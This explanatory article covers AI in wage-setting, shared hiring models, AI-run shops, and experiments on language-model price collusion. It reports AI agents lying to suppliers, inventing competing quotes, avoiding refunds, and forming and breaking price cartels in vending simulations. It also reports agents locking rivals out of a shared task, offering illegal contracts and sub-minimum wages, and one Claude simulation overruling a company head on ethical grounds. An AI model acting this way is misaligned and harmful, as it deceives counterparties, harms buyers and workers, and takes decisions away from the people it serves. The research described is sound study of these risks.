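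Employers may find it easier to keep coordinating on wages than on prices because workers are slow to change jobs. They have to search for a new job, and taking it may mean moving house. An employer that raises pay above the coordinated level therefore has to pay its existing staff more well before it attracts many new people. But employers often keep wages secret, so rivals may not notice a raise unless a shared tool pools their payroll data. Personalised pay makes secret raises cheaper, since an employer can poach a rival's workers without paying its own staff more. Critics fear both software that pools payroll data and software that personalises pay, but the two could undermine each other.

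Coordination should also be easier where only a few employers within commuting distance hire a given kind of worker, as with teachers. Such employers can hold pay down even without coordinating. *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining* (2026) estimates that if school districts in Pennsylvania set pay without union bargaining, limited competition would keep teachers' wages an average of 7% below the best level for society, and that union bargaining instead puts them 8% above it.

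It is unclear how closely employers follow each other's pay. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals responded when nearby veterans' hospitals raised nurses' wages. In another study, large low-wage employers introduced their own minimum wages, and other employers in the same labour markets did not change their pay. Software that tracks rivals' pay would matter most in markets like those in the second study, because employers there would start to respond to each other.

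### When employers share a hiring model

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms rely on the same model, can hurt employers as well as applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two employers that each want to hire one person from the same applicants. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the remaining applicant it ranks highest. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from a model that both can buy.

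Suppose one of three applicants is far better than the other two, who are equally good. A recruiter identifies her half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. The model identifies her 70% of the time and otherwise also ranks them at random. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its recruiter | 45.8% | 40.8% |
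| Employer uses the model | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each employer does better by using the model, whatever its rival does, so both use it. Both then do slightly worse than if they had kept their recruiters, because a second recruiter may notice the best applicant when the first misses her, but neither employer hires her if a shared model ranks her last.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. They prove that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate shared model would leave both employers worse off. The proof requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. It also requires that an employer hiring second does better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

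The theorem doesn't show that most shared models have this effect. In the example, a shared model leaves the employers worse off only if it recognises the best applicant between 60% and 75% of the time. A more accurate model makes both better off.

Later theoretical papers differ on how much harm monoculture does. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds that firms can do much better with their own evaluations, even if these are far noisier than the shared model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms act strategically on the shared ranking instead of following it blindly. An employer might, for instance, skip an applicant whom every rival is likely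 to pursue.

When employers use the same hiring algorithm, a single error can lead all of them to reject an applicant. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject a qualified person 20% of the time. All three reject her 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they share a model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

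Even if employers buy their models from different vendors, the models' errors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of different language models are strongly correlated. If half of each employer's wrongful rejections came from a flaw common to all three models, all three would reject the same qualified person about 10% of the time.

Hedden and Raghavan object that comparisons like 0.8% against 20% assume a fixed pass mark, so that employers with independent models hire more people. If 1,000 qualified people apply for 800 jobs, 200 will miss out whether or not employers share a model, though sharing one changes which 200. An employer with a fixed number of jobs to fill moves down its list when its first choice goes elsewhere, so an applicant whom one employer passes over may well get the next job.

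This is a good answer for a single round of hiring, but it is weaker over several years. If a shared model keeps the same flaw for five years, the same 200 people could be out of work throughout. If errors were independent, different people would miss out each year, and most would soon find a job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms regularly experiment with their algorithms, but this helps only if the changes remove the flaw.

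They also doubt that monoculture makes employers more likely to shut out a whole group, such as one race or gender. A single biased model could do so, but so could a mixture of models, and bias may be easier to find and correct in a single model, though only if someone checks for it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

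Employers could also combine several models into one. If all three employers used the majority vote of three independent models, each with a 20% error rate, they would wrongly reject 10.4% of qualified people instead of 20%. The gain shrinks if the models make the same mistakes, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether combining models is practical.

A shared model could also weaken the bargaining position of people who already have jobs. Suppose a warehouse's hiring model gives one of its own workers an undeservedly low score, and other local employers use the same model. The warehouse then knows that she would struggle to find another job. She might once have left for any job paying more than 20, but if her only alternative is unemployment, she may stay for a wage of 12. If the warehouse sets pay individually, it could offer her only 12.

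## The view that AI managers will not reliably pursue the owner's profit

The four predictions assume that a firm pursues its owner's profit, or at least a goal the owner chose. Some economists and computer scientists doubt that an AI agent will do this. If they are right, models of profit-seeking firms may be a poor guide to markets with AI managers. The evidence comes from a few small shops and simulated businesses, where some agents gave stock away and others organised cartels.

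### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's instructions to an employment contract. Such contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every situation and courts cannot check everything that happens. Designers face the same obstacles when they specify an AI's goal. The two therefore expect a gap between the stated goal and the owner's real wishes in almost every case, however careful the designer. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

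Contracts between people have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for breaking it or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A rule against breaking things wouldn't fully solve this, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that somebody needs urgently enough to justify breaking the vase.

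The same problem arises in a shop if a refund costs 5 but refusing it loses future business worth 10. An agent whose goal is this month's balance will refuse, which saves 5 this month but leaves the owner 5 worse off overall. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can worsen performance on what isn't, and gave this as a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary instead of tying their pay to test scores. An owner may similarly do better with an agent that pursues monthly profit less aggressively.

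In the coffee market, two agents that pursued revenue instead of profit would push the price from 6 to 4, and each firm would earn 8 instead of 18. Tacit collusion would also be difficult with an agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks, because its discounts would keep undercutting the high price. But mistakes can also raise prices. An agent that slightly overestimated its costs would help its owner, just like a manager she had told to use a cost above the true one.

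### A hired manager and an AI agent

An AI agent should work harder than a human manager. Most people dislike effort, so owners monitor their managers and pay them bonuses. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can, at least in principle, give an AI agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk.

Good incentives are harder to provide. An owner who cannot observe a manager's work could, in theory, sell him the business for a fixed sum. The manager would then keep all the profit and have the same incentives as any owner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for an AI is to give it the owner's true goal, which nobody knows how to write down. They suggest a partial version, in which designers also reward an agent for wider results, such as keeping staff or avoiding bad publicity.

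A human manager who cheats customers may have to pay damages and may lose their career. An AI agent has neither savings nor a career, so someone else has to be liable. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule requiring every agent to have a registered person or company that is liable for all its actions. But courts rarely hold people responsible for things they could not foresee or control, and an agent with a goal as broad as making $1 million may do many such things. The law could instead treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations, and require them to hold assets that a court could seize. That would compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if its designers had designed it to avoid losing the assets.

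Owners usually have some idea of what a human manager wants for himself, but an AI agent's aims may be harder to guess. In a simulation that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, its language model Claude overruled the head of a company on ethical grounds. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that this was an example of AI out of control even if its motives were good.

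Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's willingness to consult people could reveal its aims. An agent loses more from being corrected if its aims differ from its owner's, so an agent with hidden aims should ask less often. But they note that such an agent could fake this willingness by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with the owner.

Copies of one agent also tend to make the same mistakes, just as employers do when they use the same hiring model. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another, agents that shared a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

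### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-documented trial of an AI manager. For about a month, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. Staff from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

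The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius undercharged. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave some goods away. When a customer pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if they were 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In the coffee market, a firm that cut its price of 6 by 25% for all customers would earn 13.5 instead of 18, even if its rival didn't respond.

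Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. But this willingness doesn't explain every error. Claudius didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer versions of Claude and better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and checked purchases before Claudius could make them.

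Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price, while a discount gave up only part of it. Cash turned down over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because it ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic got better results from a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and more realistic promises.

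Twice, people had to stop the agents from doing something illegal. Claudius and Cash were ready to promise an employee onions in January at a fixed price until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage. A human shopkeeper might not have known about the onion law, but would probably have known about the minimum wage.

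### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs then tried the idea with more money and with human employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and told an agent called Luna to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, as SFist (2026) reported when the shop opened in April. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a company credit card. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It referred broken tools and strategic doubts to a "Board". The two full-time workers were legally employees of Andon Labs and had guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026).

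KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. By August, the shop had made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna had failed to schedule staff for the opening. It had also ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. Two visitors spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. Luna was offline when they came, and the employee in the shop was not authorized to take payment.

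Andon Labs' café in Stockholm divides work in a similar way. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, took charge on April 18, 2026. It set the menu prices, hired the staff, kept the accounts and applied for food permits, while human baristas made the coffee (Business Today, 2026). *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's purchase of 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that were supposed to be fresh.

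None of these trials had a comparison shop with a human manager, and many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months. The trials are also a poor guide to how often AI managers make mistakes. Anthropic's employees tried to trick Claudius more than ordinary customers would. Odd purchases also make better stories than sensible ones, and Andon Labs benefits from the attention. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop other than marketing. The trials are good evidence that particular failures can happen, and that people had to step in to contain some of them. Estimating what an AI manager would earn for an owner would require trials in many more shops, some of them with human managers.

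### The dismissal in August 2026

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna was not ruthless and did not act alone, although some headlines made it sound that way.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the policy called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will have been late at least three times by the ninth shift, so a manager who followed the policy would probably have acted early. But the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. Luna gave informal warnings and arranged extra training, and the lateness continued.

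Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The question about fit was almost a leading one, so it is hard to know what Luna would have done on its own. Andon Labs stresses that this was a single event and that it had to remind Luna to act. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner, and an employee at the shop told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

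Luna let its own rule lapse even though it could watch the shop through security cameras, which doesn't fit well with the prediction that software will give employers more power. But a firm that wanted strict management could presumably buy software that keeps track of its rules.

### Agents that pursue profit too hard

Claudius and Luna were too lenient. In simulations where money is the only score, agents have often gone wrong in the opposite direction.

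In Andon Labs' main simulation, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the final balance, averaged over five runs, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. The model did so partly by lying. It falsely told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut, as Claude World recounts. Looking back on the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes. Because the score covers only one year, it leaves out most of the future sales a business would lose by making customers unhappy.

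Agents have also fixed prices in a version where they compete at the same location. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They could email each other under human pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, as Reece (2026) relays from TechCrunch. The cut reduced Sol's margin on each bottle by only 1.5% and gave it a chance to win the other two's customers.

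*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Sol came first with about $7,400, and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a business alone, according to TechFeed, though some outlets reported that figure as its result in this contest.

Anthropic's multi-agent report of August 2026 describes a simpler pricing game in which three to eight agents sold a product with a wholesale cost of 10, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because competing sellers of an identical product would also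 end up at the same price, though it would be close to 10. Experiments can distinguish collusion from competition by comparing prices with the competitive level.

These cartels are consistent with the view that AI managers are unreliable, as well as with the prediction of collusion, because fines can make a price agreement unprofitable for the owner. Suppose an agreement adds 1,000 to a firm's profit and brings a one in ten chance of a fine of 20,000. The owner loses 1,000 on average, but an agent whose score leaves out fines will still make the agreement.

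Some owners may prefer not to know how their agent makes money. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among people who had to delegate the reporting to software, about three quarters were honest if they had to give it explicit rules, but only 12–16% were if they just chose a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. In further experiments with written instructions, language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest requests.

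A vague goal therefore lets an owner benefit from cheating without having to ask for it. The stakes in these experiments were small, and a company that could face a lawsuit might be more careful. Still, owners may sometimes deliberately give the kind of incomplete instructions that worry Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Many of these errors came from older models. Claudius made its worst mistakes while running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and by the time of the dismissal Anthropic had released stronger models than the one Luna used. In the simulated vending business, the average final balance rose from just under $5,500 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to $11,182 with Opus 5.

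Newer agents also cope better with conflicting orders, which are common in companies. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 sabotaged each other, and most of their runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

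Honesty has not improved as steadily as competence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deception. But it also earned less, so an owner who chose a manager by its final balance would not have chosen it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published the next month, reports that the old tactics returned. Fable 5 invented a competing quote to pressure a supplier, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs in Andon Labs' other business simulations.

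Agents may already know many of the rules they break. Anthropic concludes from its multi-agent experiments that the models understand in the abstract that other parties have their own incentives, but don't act on this unless prompted. Luna likewise applied its attendance policy only after someone brought it up. Owners can add compulsory checks for errors they have already seen, like the checks that improved Claudius's prices. For errors they haven't seen, they still need people who can step in, and paying those people reduces the savings from using an AI manager.

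## Do language-model sellers keep prices high when conditions vary?

Language models can keep prices high without the hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice that Q-learning programs need, which removes one of the main reasons to doubt that pricing software will collude. In the simplest laboratory market, two copies of the same model usually charge well above the competitive price. Real competitors differ in their goals, data and software, and their staff can overrule a price, so researchers have begun to vary these conditions.

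### Two copies of one model

Fish and colleagues used the market in which Calvano and colleagues had tested Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each firm's price for 300 periods. In every period, each copy received its unit cost, the notes it had written the period before and a record of the last 100 periods. The record listed both firms' prices but only that copy's own sales and profits. The copies could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer.

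Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, running each 21 times and looking at the last 50 periods. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The cautious one added an instruction not to undermine profitability. The aggressive one encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With the aggressive prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the collusion index was about 0.55. With the cautious prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. An owner could easily write either prompt without thinking of collusion.

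The models' notes sometimes mentioned the danger of a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a finished run, deleted the model's notes and inserted one sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops. The model then charged 0.039 more on average than in the original run. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both tests deleted the original notes, so the deletion alone can't explain the opposite results. But both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Concern about price wars seems to explain part of the high prices, though changing one sentence in one period may understate how much.

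It is less clear that the models punished price cuts. When a rival lowered its price by 1, a model with the cautious prompt charged about 0.10 less in the next period, and one with the aggressive prompt about 0.02 less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But a firm that picks its best price for the current round also lowers its price when its rival does, by 0.25 for each cut of 1 in the coffee market.

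Prices stayed high when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality. They also stayed high in February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the collusion index was only about 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, the index would have been about 0.9, so prices must have varied a lot between sellers or between runs. GPT-5.2 earned less from its high prices than GPT-4 had.

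### Impatient sellers and sellers with less data

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports experiments in the same market with a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods, stopping a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Each prompt stated the seller's discount factor.

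Two patient sellers, with a discount factor of 0.95, charged 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. Two impatient sellers, with a discount factor of 0, charged the competitive price. When a patient seller faced an impatient one, the average price was 1.62, 10% above the competitive level. The theory of tacit collusion predicts lower prices when one seller is less patient.

The remaining 10% may come from the advantage of committing to a price first, rather than from collusion. Brown and MacKay found this advantage for firms that reprice at different speeds. In this market, a seller that knows its rival will always choose the best price for the current round does best by charging about 1.64, and the rival's best response is about 1.55. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

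Fish and colleagues had also tried to make their sellers less patient, by adding to the aggressive prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The two results are compatible because a mild preference for earlier profit shouldn't prevent collusion, whereas a discount factor of 0 rules out any concern for the future. The new wording also made the models 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars in their notes, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

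Differences in data had a slightly larger effect than differences in patience. When one seller could see its rival's past prices and the other could not, the average price was only 7% above the competitive level. In theory, a seller is more tempted to cut its price if the rival may not notice. If the chance of detection in the coffee market falls from 100% to 50%, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.53 to 0.69. At a 10% chance, the required factor is 0.92, still below the 0.95 used in the experiment.

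So theory alone doesn't explain why the price fell so far. In a typical run, the seller without price data settled on 1.60 early and stayed there when its rival tried higher prices. The rival eventually settled on 1.55, close to the best response to a fixed price of 1.60 (about 1.53).

The researchers repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, in five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was impatient and to 2.09 when one lacked price data. Differences between sellers again lowered prices, but not enough to help buyers much, and probably raised the sellers' profits. If both sellers charged the average price, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for two patient sellers and 0.96 when one was impatient. Two impatient sellers charged only 1.05, barely more than the cost of 1.

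### More sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports price rises of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five patient sellers, all measured against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. More sellers would lower the competitive price even if nobody colluded, so the fall to 3% overstates how much collusion declines. The last column of the table compares each price with the competitive price for the same number of sellers, calculated from the market's demand formula.

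| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

By this measure, prices were as high with four sellers as with two. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, though the models might have chosen 2.00 only because it is a round number. Five sellers never reached a stable price within 1,000 periods. Their figure of 1.51 is the average across runs of the lowest price any of them charged in the last period.

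Sellers took longer to agree on a price when there were more of them. Two sellers needed 195 periods on average, three needed 208 and four needed 542. If each period is a day, four sellers would need about a year and a half, and costs and demand would have to stay the same throughout. If they reprice every ten minutes, they would need less than four days.

### Sellers that use different models

Competing firms may buy their software from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested four sellers in a larger version of the same market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. Lee compared 11 types of market: four in which all sellers used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one in which each seller used a different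 model. Lee ran each type 20 times, for 200 periods each time, with a prompt based on Fish and colleagues' cautious version.

The table gives the average price and collusion index over the last 50 periods. For mixed markets, the last column shows the average of the models' indexes in single-model markets, which is the index to expect if mixing had no effect.

| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Average of the models' own markets |
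|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

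In 14 of GPT's 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, and buyers as a group were worse off than under a cartel. GPT's negative index therefore does not mean that it competed, although a regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken this market for a competitive one.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers did better than expected, and those with Claude but not Gemini did worse. Given the number of comparisons, the evidence for any single pair is weak. It is stronger for the market with all four models, where half of the runs ended near the competitive price.

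Much of this comes from the first 30 periods. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices, but after period 30 they rarely changed them, so a market that started higher usually stayed higher. GPT never settled on a price, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

These high prices do not look much like tacit collusion in the strict sense, because sellers mostly did not punish later price cuts. After period 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller did so 18% of the time. In four runs, all the Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about sixteen times as much in a single round by cutting its price to 1.80. Some of the models' notes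 described the price of 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the sellers' behavior is better described as a failure to try other prices.

### Why the price leader earns least

When Gemini sellers faced DeepSeek sellers, Gemini pushed prices up but DeepSeek profited more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Gemini's index was 0.59, compared with 0.72 when it faced only its own copies, while DeepSeek's was 0.87, compared with 0.24.

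The price difference can be small. In the coffee market, a leader charging 7.5 earns about 19.4, while a follower charging 7.3 earns about 21.1. Both still earn more than the competitive profit of 18, so the leader has some reason to put up with the undercutting. It could raise its profit to 20.2 for a round by matching the price of 7.3, but the follower might then undercut it again. Gemini mostly held its price, so the follower kept the extra sales.

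In the two-by-two markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini, the price leader, therefore earned the least of the models that colluded. GPT earned even less because its prices tended to be too high just after others had cut theirs and too low just after others had raised theirs.

Fish and colleagues found something similar when a seller with the cautious prompt faced one with the aggressive prompt. Both charged supracompetitive prices, but the cautious seller charged more and earned less. This difference may matter more for the future of collusion than the average index. If owners can see that a follower earns more than a leader, they may all try to buy the follower, leaving no seller to push the price up. Prices might then end near the competitive level, as they did in half the runs of DeepSeek's own market.

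### Why two studies disagree about diversity

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that differences between sellers break up collusion, while Lee finds that mixing models has no reliable effect. The first study mostly tested cases where one seller had a different goal or less data, which gave it a reason to compete or made coordination harder. Lee's sellers all had the same goal and data and differed only in the model they used. The first study's closest test to Lee's paired a larger and a smaller version of one model. Prices stayed high in that test too, at 21% above the competitive level, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

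The studies also used different baselines. One compared the pair with one patient and one impatient seller to two patient sellers, the most collusive pair available. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of its parts. By Lee's standard, impatience has almost no special effect in a mixed pair. Two patient sellers charged 22% above the competitive price and two impatient sellers 0%, an average of 11%, and the mixed pair charged 10%.

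Pairing a language model with a very different kind of software did prevent a stable high price. When a DeepSeek model faced a Q-learning program that had trained against another Q-learner, their prices never settled. The lower of the two final prices was 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above it if the program was still learning. A competition authority that wanted to encourage diversity would therefore need to know whether firms were using different kinds of software or only different language models. Two firms that buy different language models but give them the same goal and data may still keep prices high.

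Lee's ranking of the models will probably not last. He used the cheapest model from each company and set its reasoning to the lowest level, to keep the comparison fair and the cost of 176,000 pricing decisions manageable. More careful reasoning might have quickly ended the runs at 3.00, and might also have led the models to punish price cuts.

### What the model gets to see

The same model can compete or keep prices high, depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash and two main designs. In the first, which resembled Fish and colleagues' design, the model receives a full record of past prices, including the rival's, and sets a price every period. In the second, the model receives only a summary of how each of 21 possible prices has performed for its own firm. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each price, and a simple program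 uses those probabilities to draw prices. The second design is much cheaper to run because it calls the model less often.

Buyers kept 15% of the total surplus when two sellers of identical goods both used the full record, and 95% when both used the summaries. The full record is therefore enough to keep prices high even with identical goods, where sellers using most of the older learning methods end up competing.

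To find out which part of the design mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to the market with a competitive price of 1.47 and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the rise above the competitive level, as did replacing the full record with a summary. The complete cheaper design brought prices down to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. These figures are rough because each version was run only five times and the results varied a lot.

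A summary probably matters because it loses the order of events. A full record shows that a rival cut its price the day after the model cut its own, while a table of average profits shows only which prices earned more. The models' notes fit this explanation. When the models had the full record and could see rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden.

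Hiding rivals' prices may work less well if it applies to only one seller. In a single run, one seller saw the full record, while the other saw summaries that left out its rival's price. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. Their average price was about 60% of the way from cost to the most that buyers would pay. The seller with less information took 71% of the profit, so the follower again earned more than the leader.

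Firms may have a reason to buy language models even where the models lower prices. Against four older learning methods, the cheaper design earned 71–72% of the two firms' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. The advantage disappeared against some methods that take the rival's price into account. In one run, such a method priced just below a language model's high price and earned 71% of the profit. The model abandoned its high price after about 200 periods.

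### When people can undercut or override the software

A firm that uses pricing software may face a competitor that doesn't. The best test of this so far is an experiment in which Normann and colleagues offered participants a collusive pricing algorithm, although the algorithm was a Q-learning program that had finished training rather than a language model. Two sellers offered an identical good that cost nothing to make. They could charge whole numbers from 0 to 5, and 60 buyers would each pay up to 4. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

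In the first of five games, the average market price was 3.2 in the group that could hand over pricing completely to an algorithm, 2.1 in the group that could override the algorithm, and 2.5 in the group that had no algorithm. By the last game, the group without an algorithm had learned to cooperate and charged the most, at 3.1. The group that could hand over pricing charged 2.7, and the group that could override the algorithm charged 2.2.

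The algorithm starts at 4 and stays there as long as its rival does. If the rival undercuts it, the algorithm charges 1 until both have charged 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. Some participants who set their own prices took advantage of this. They charged 3 in one round and won every customer, then charged 1 in the next so that the algorithm would forgive them. Here is what each seller earns per round:

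| | Participant | Algorithm user |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 4 | 120 | 120 |
| Participant charges 3 | 180 | 0 |
| Both charge 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Average of the two-round cycle | 105 | 15 |

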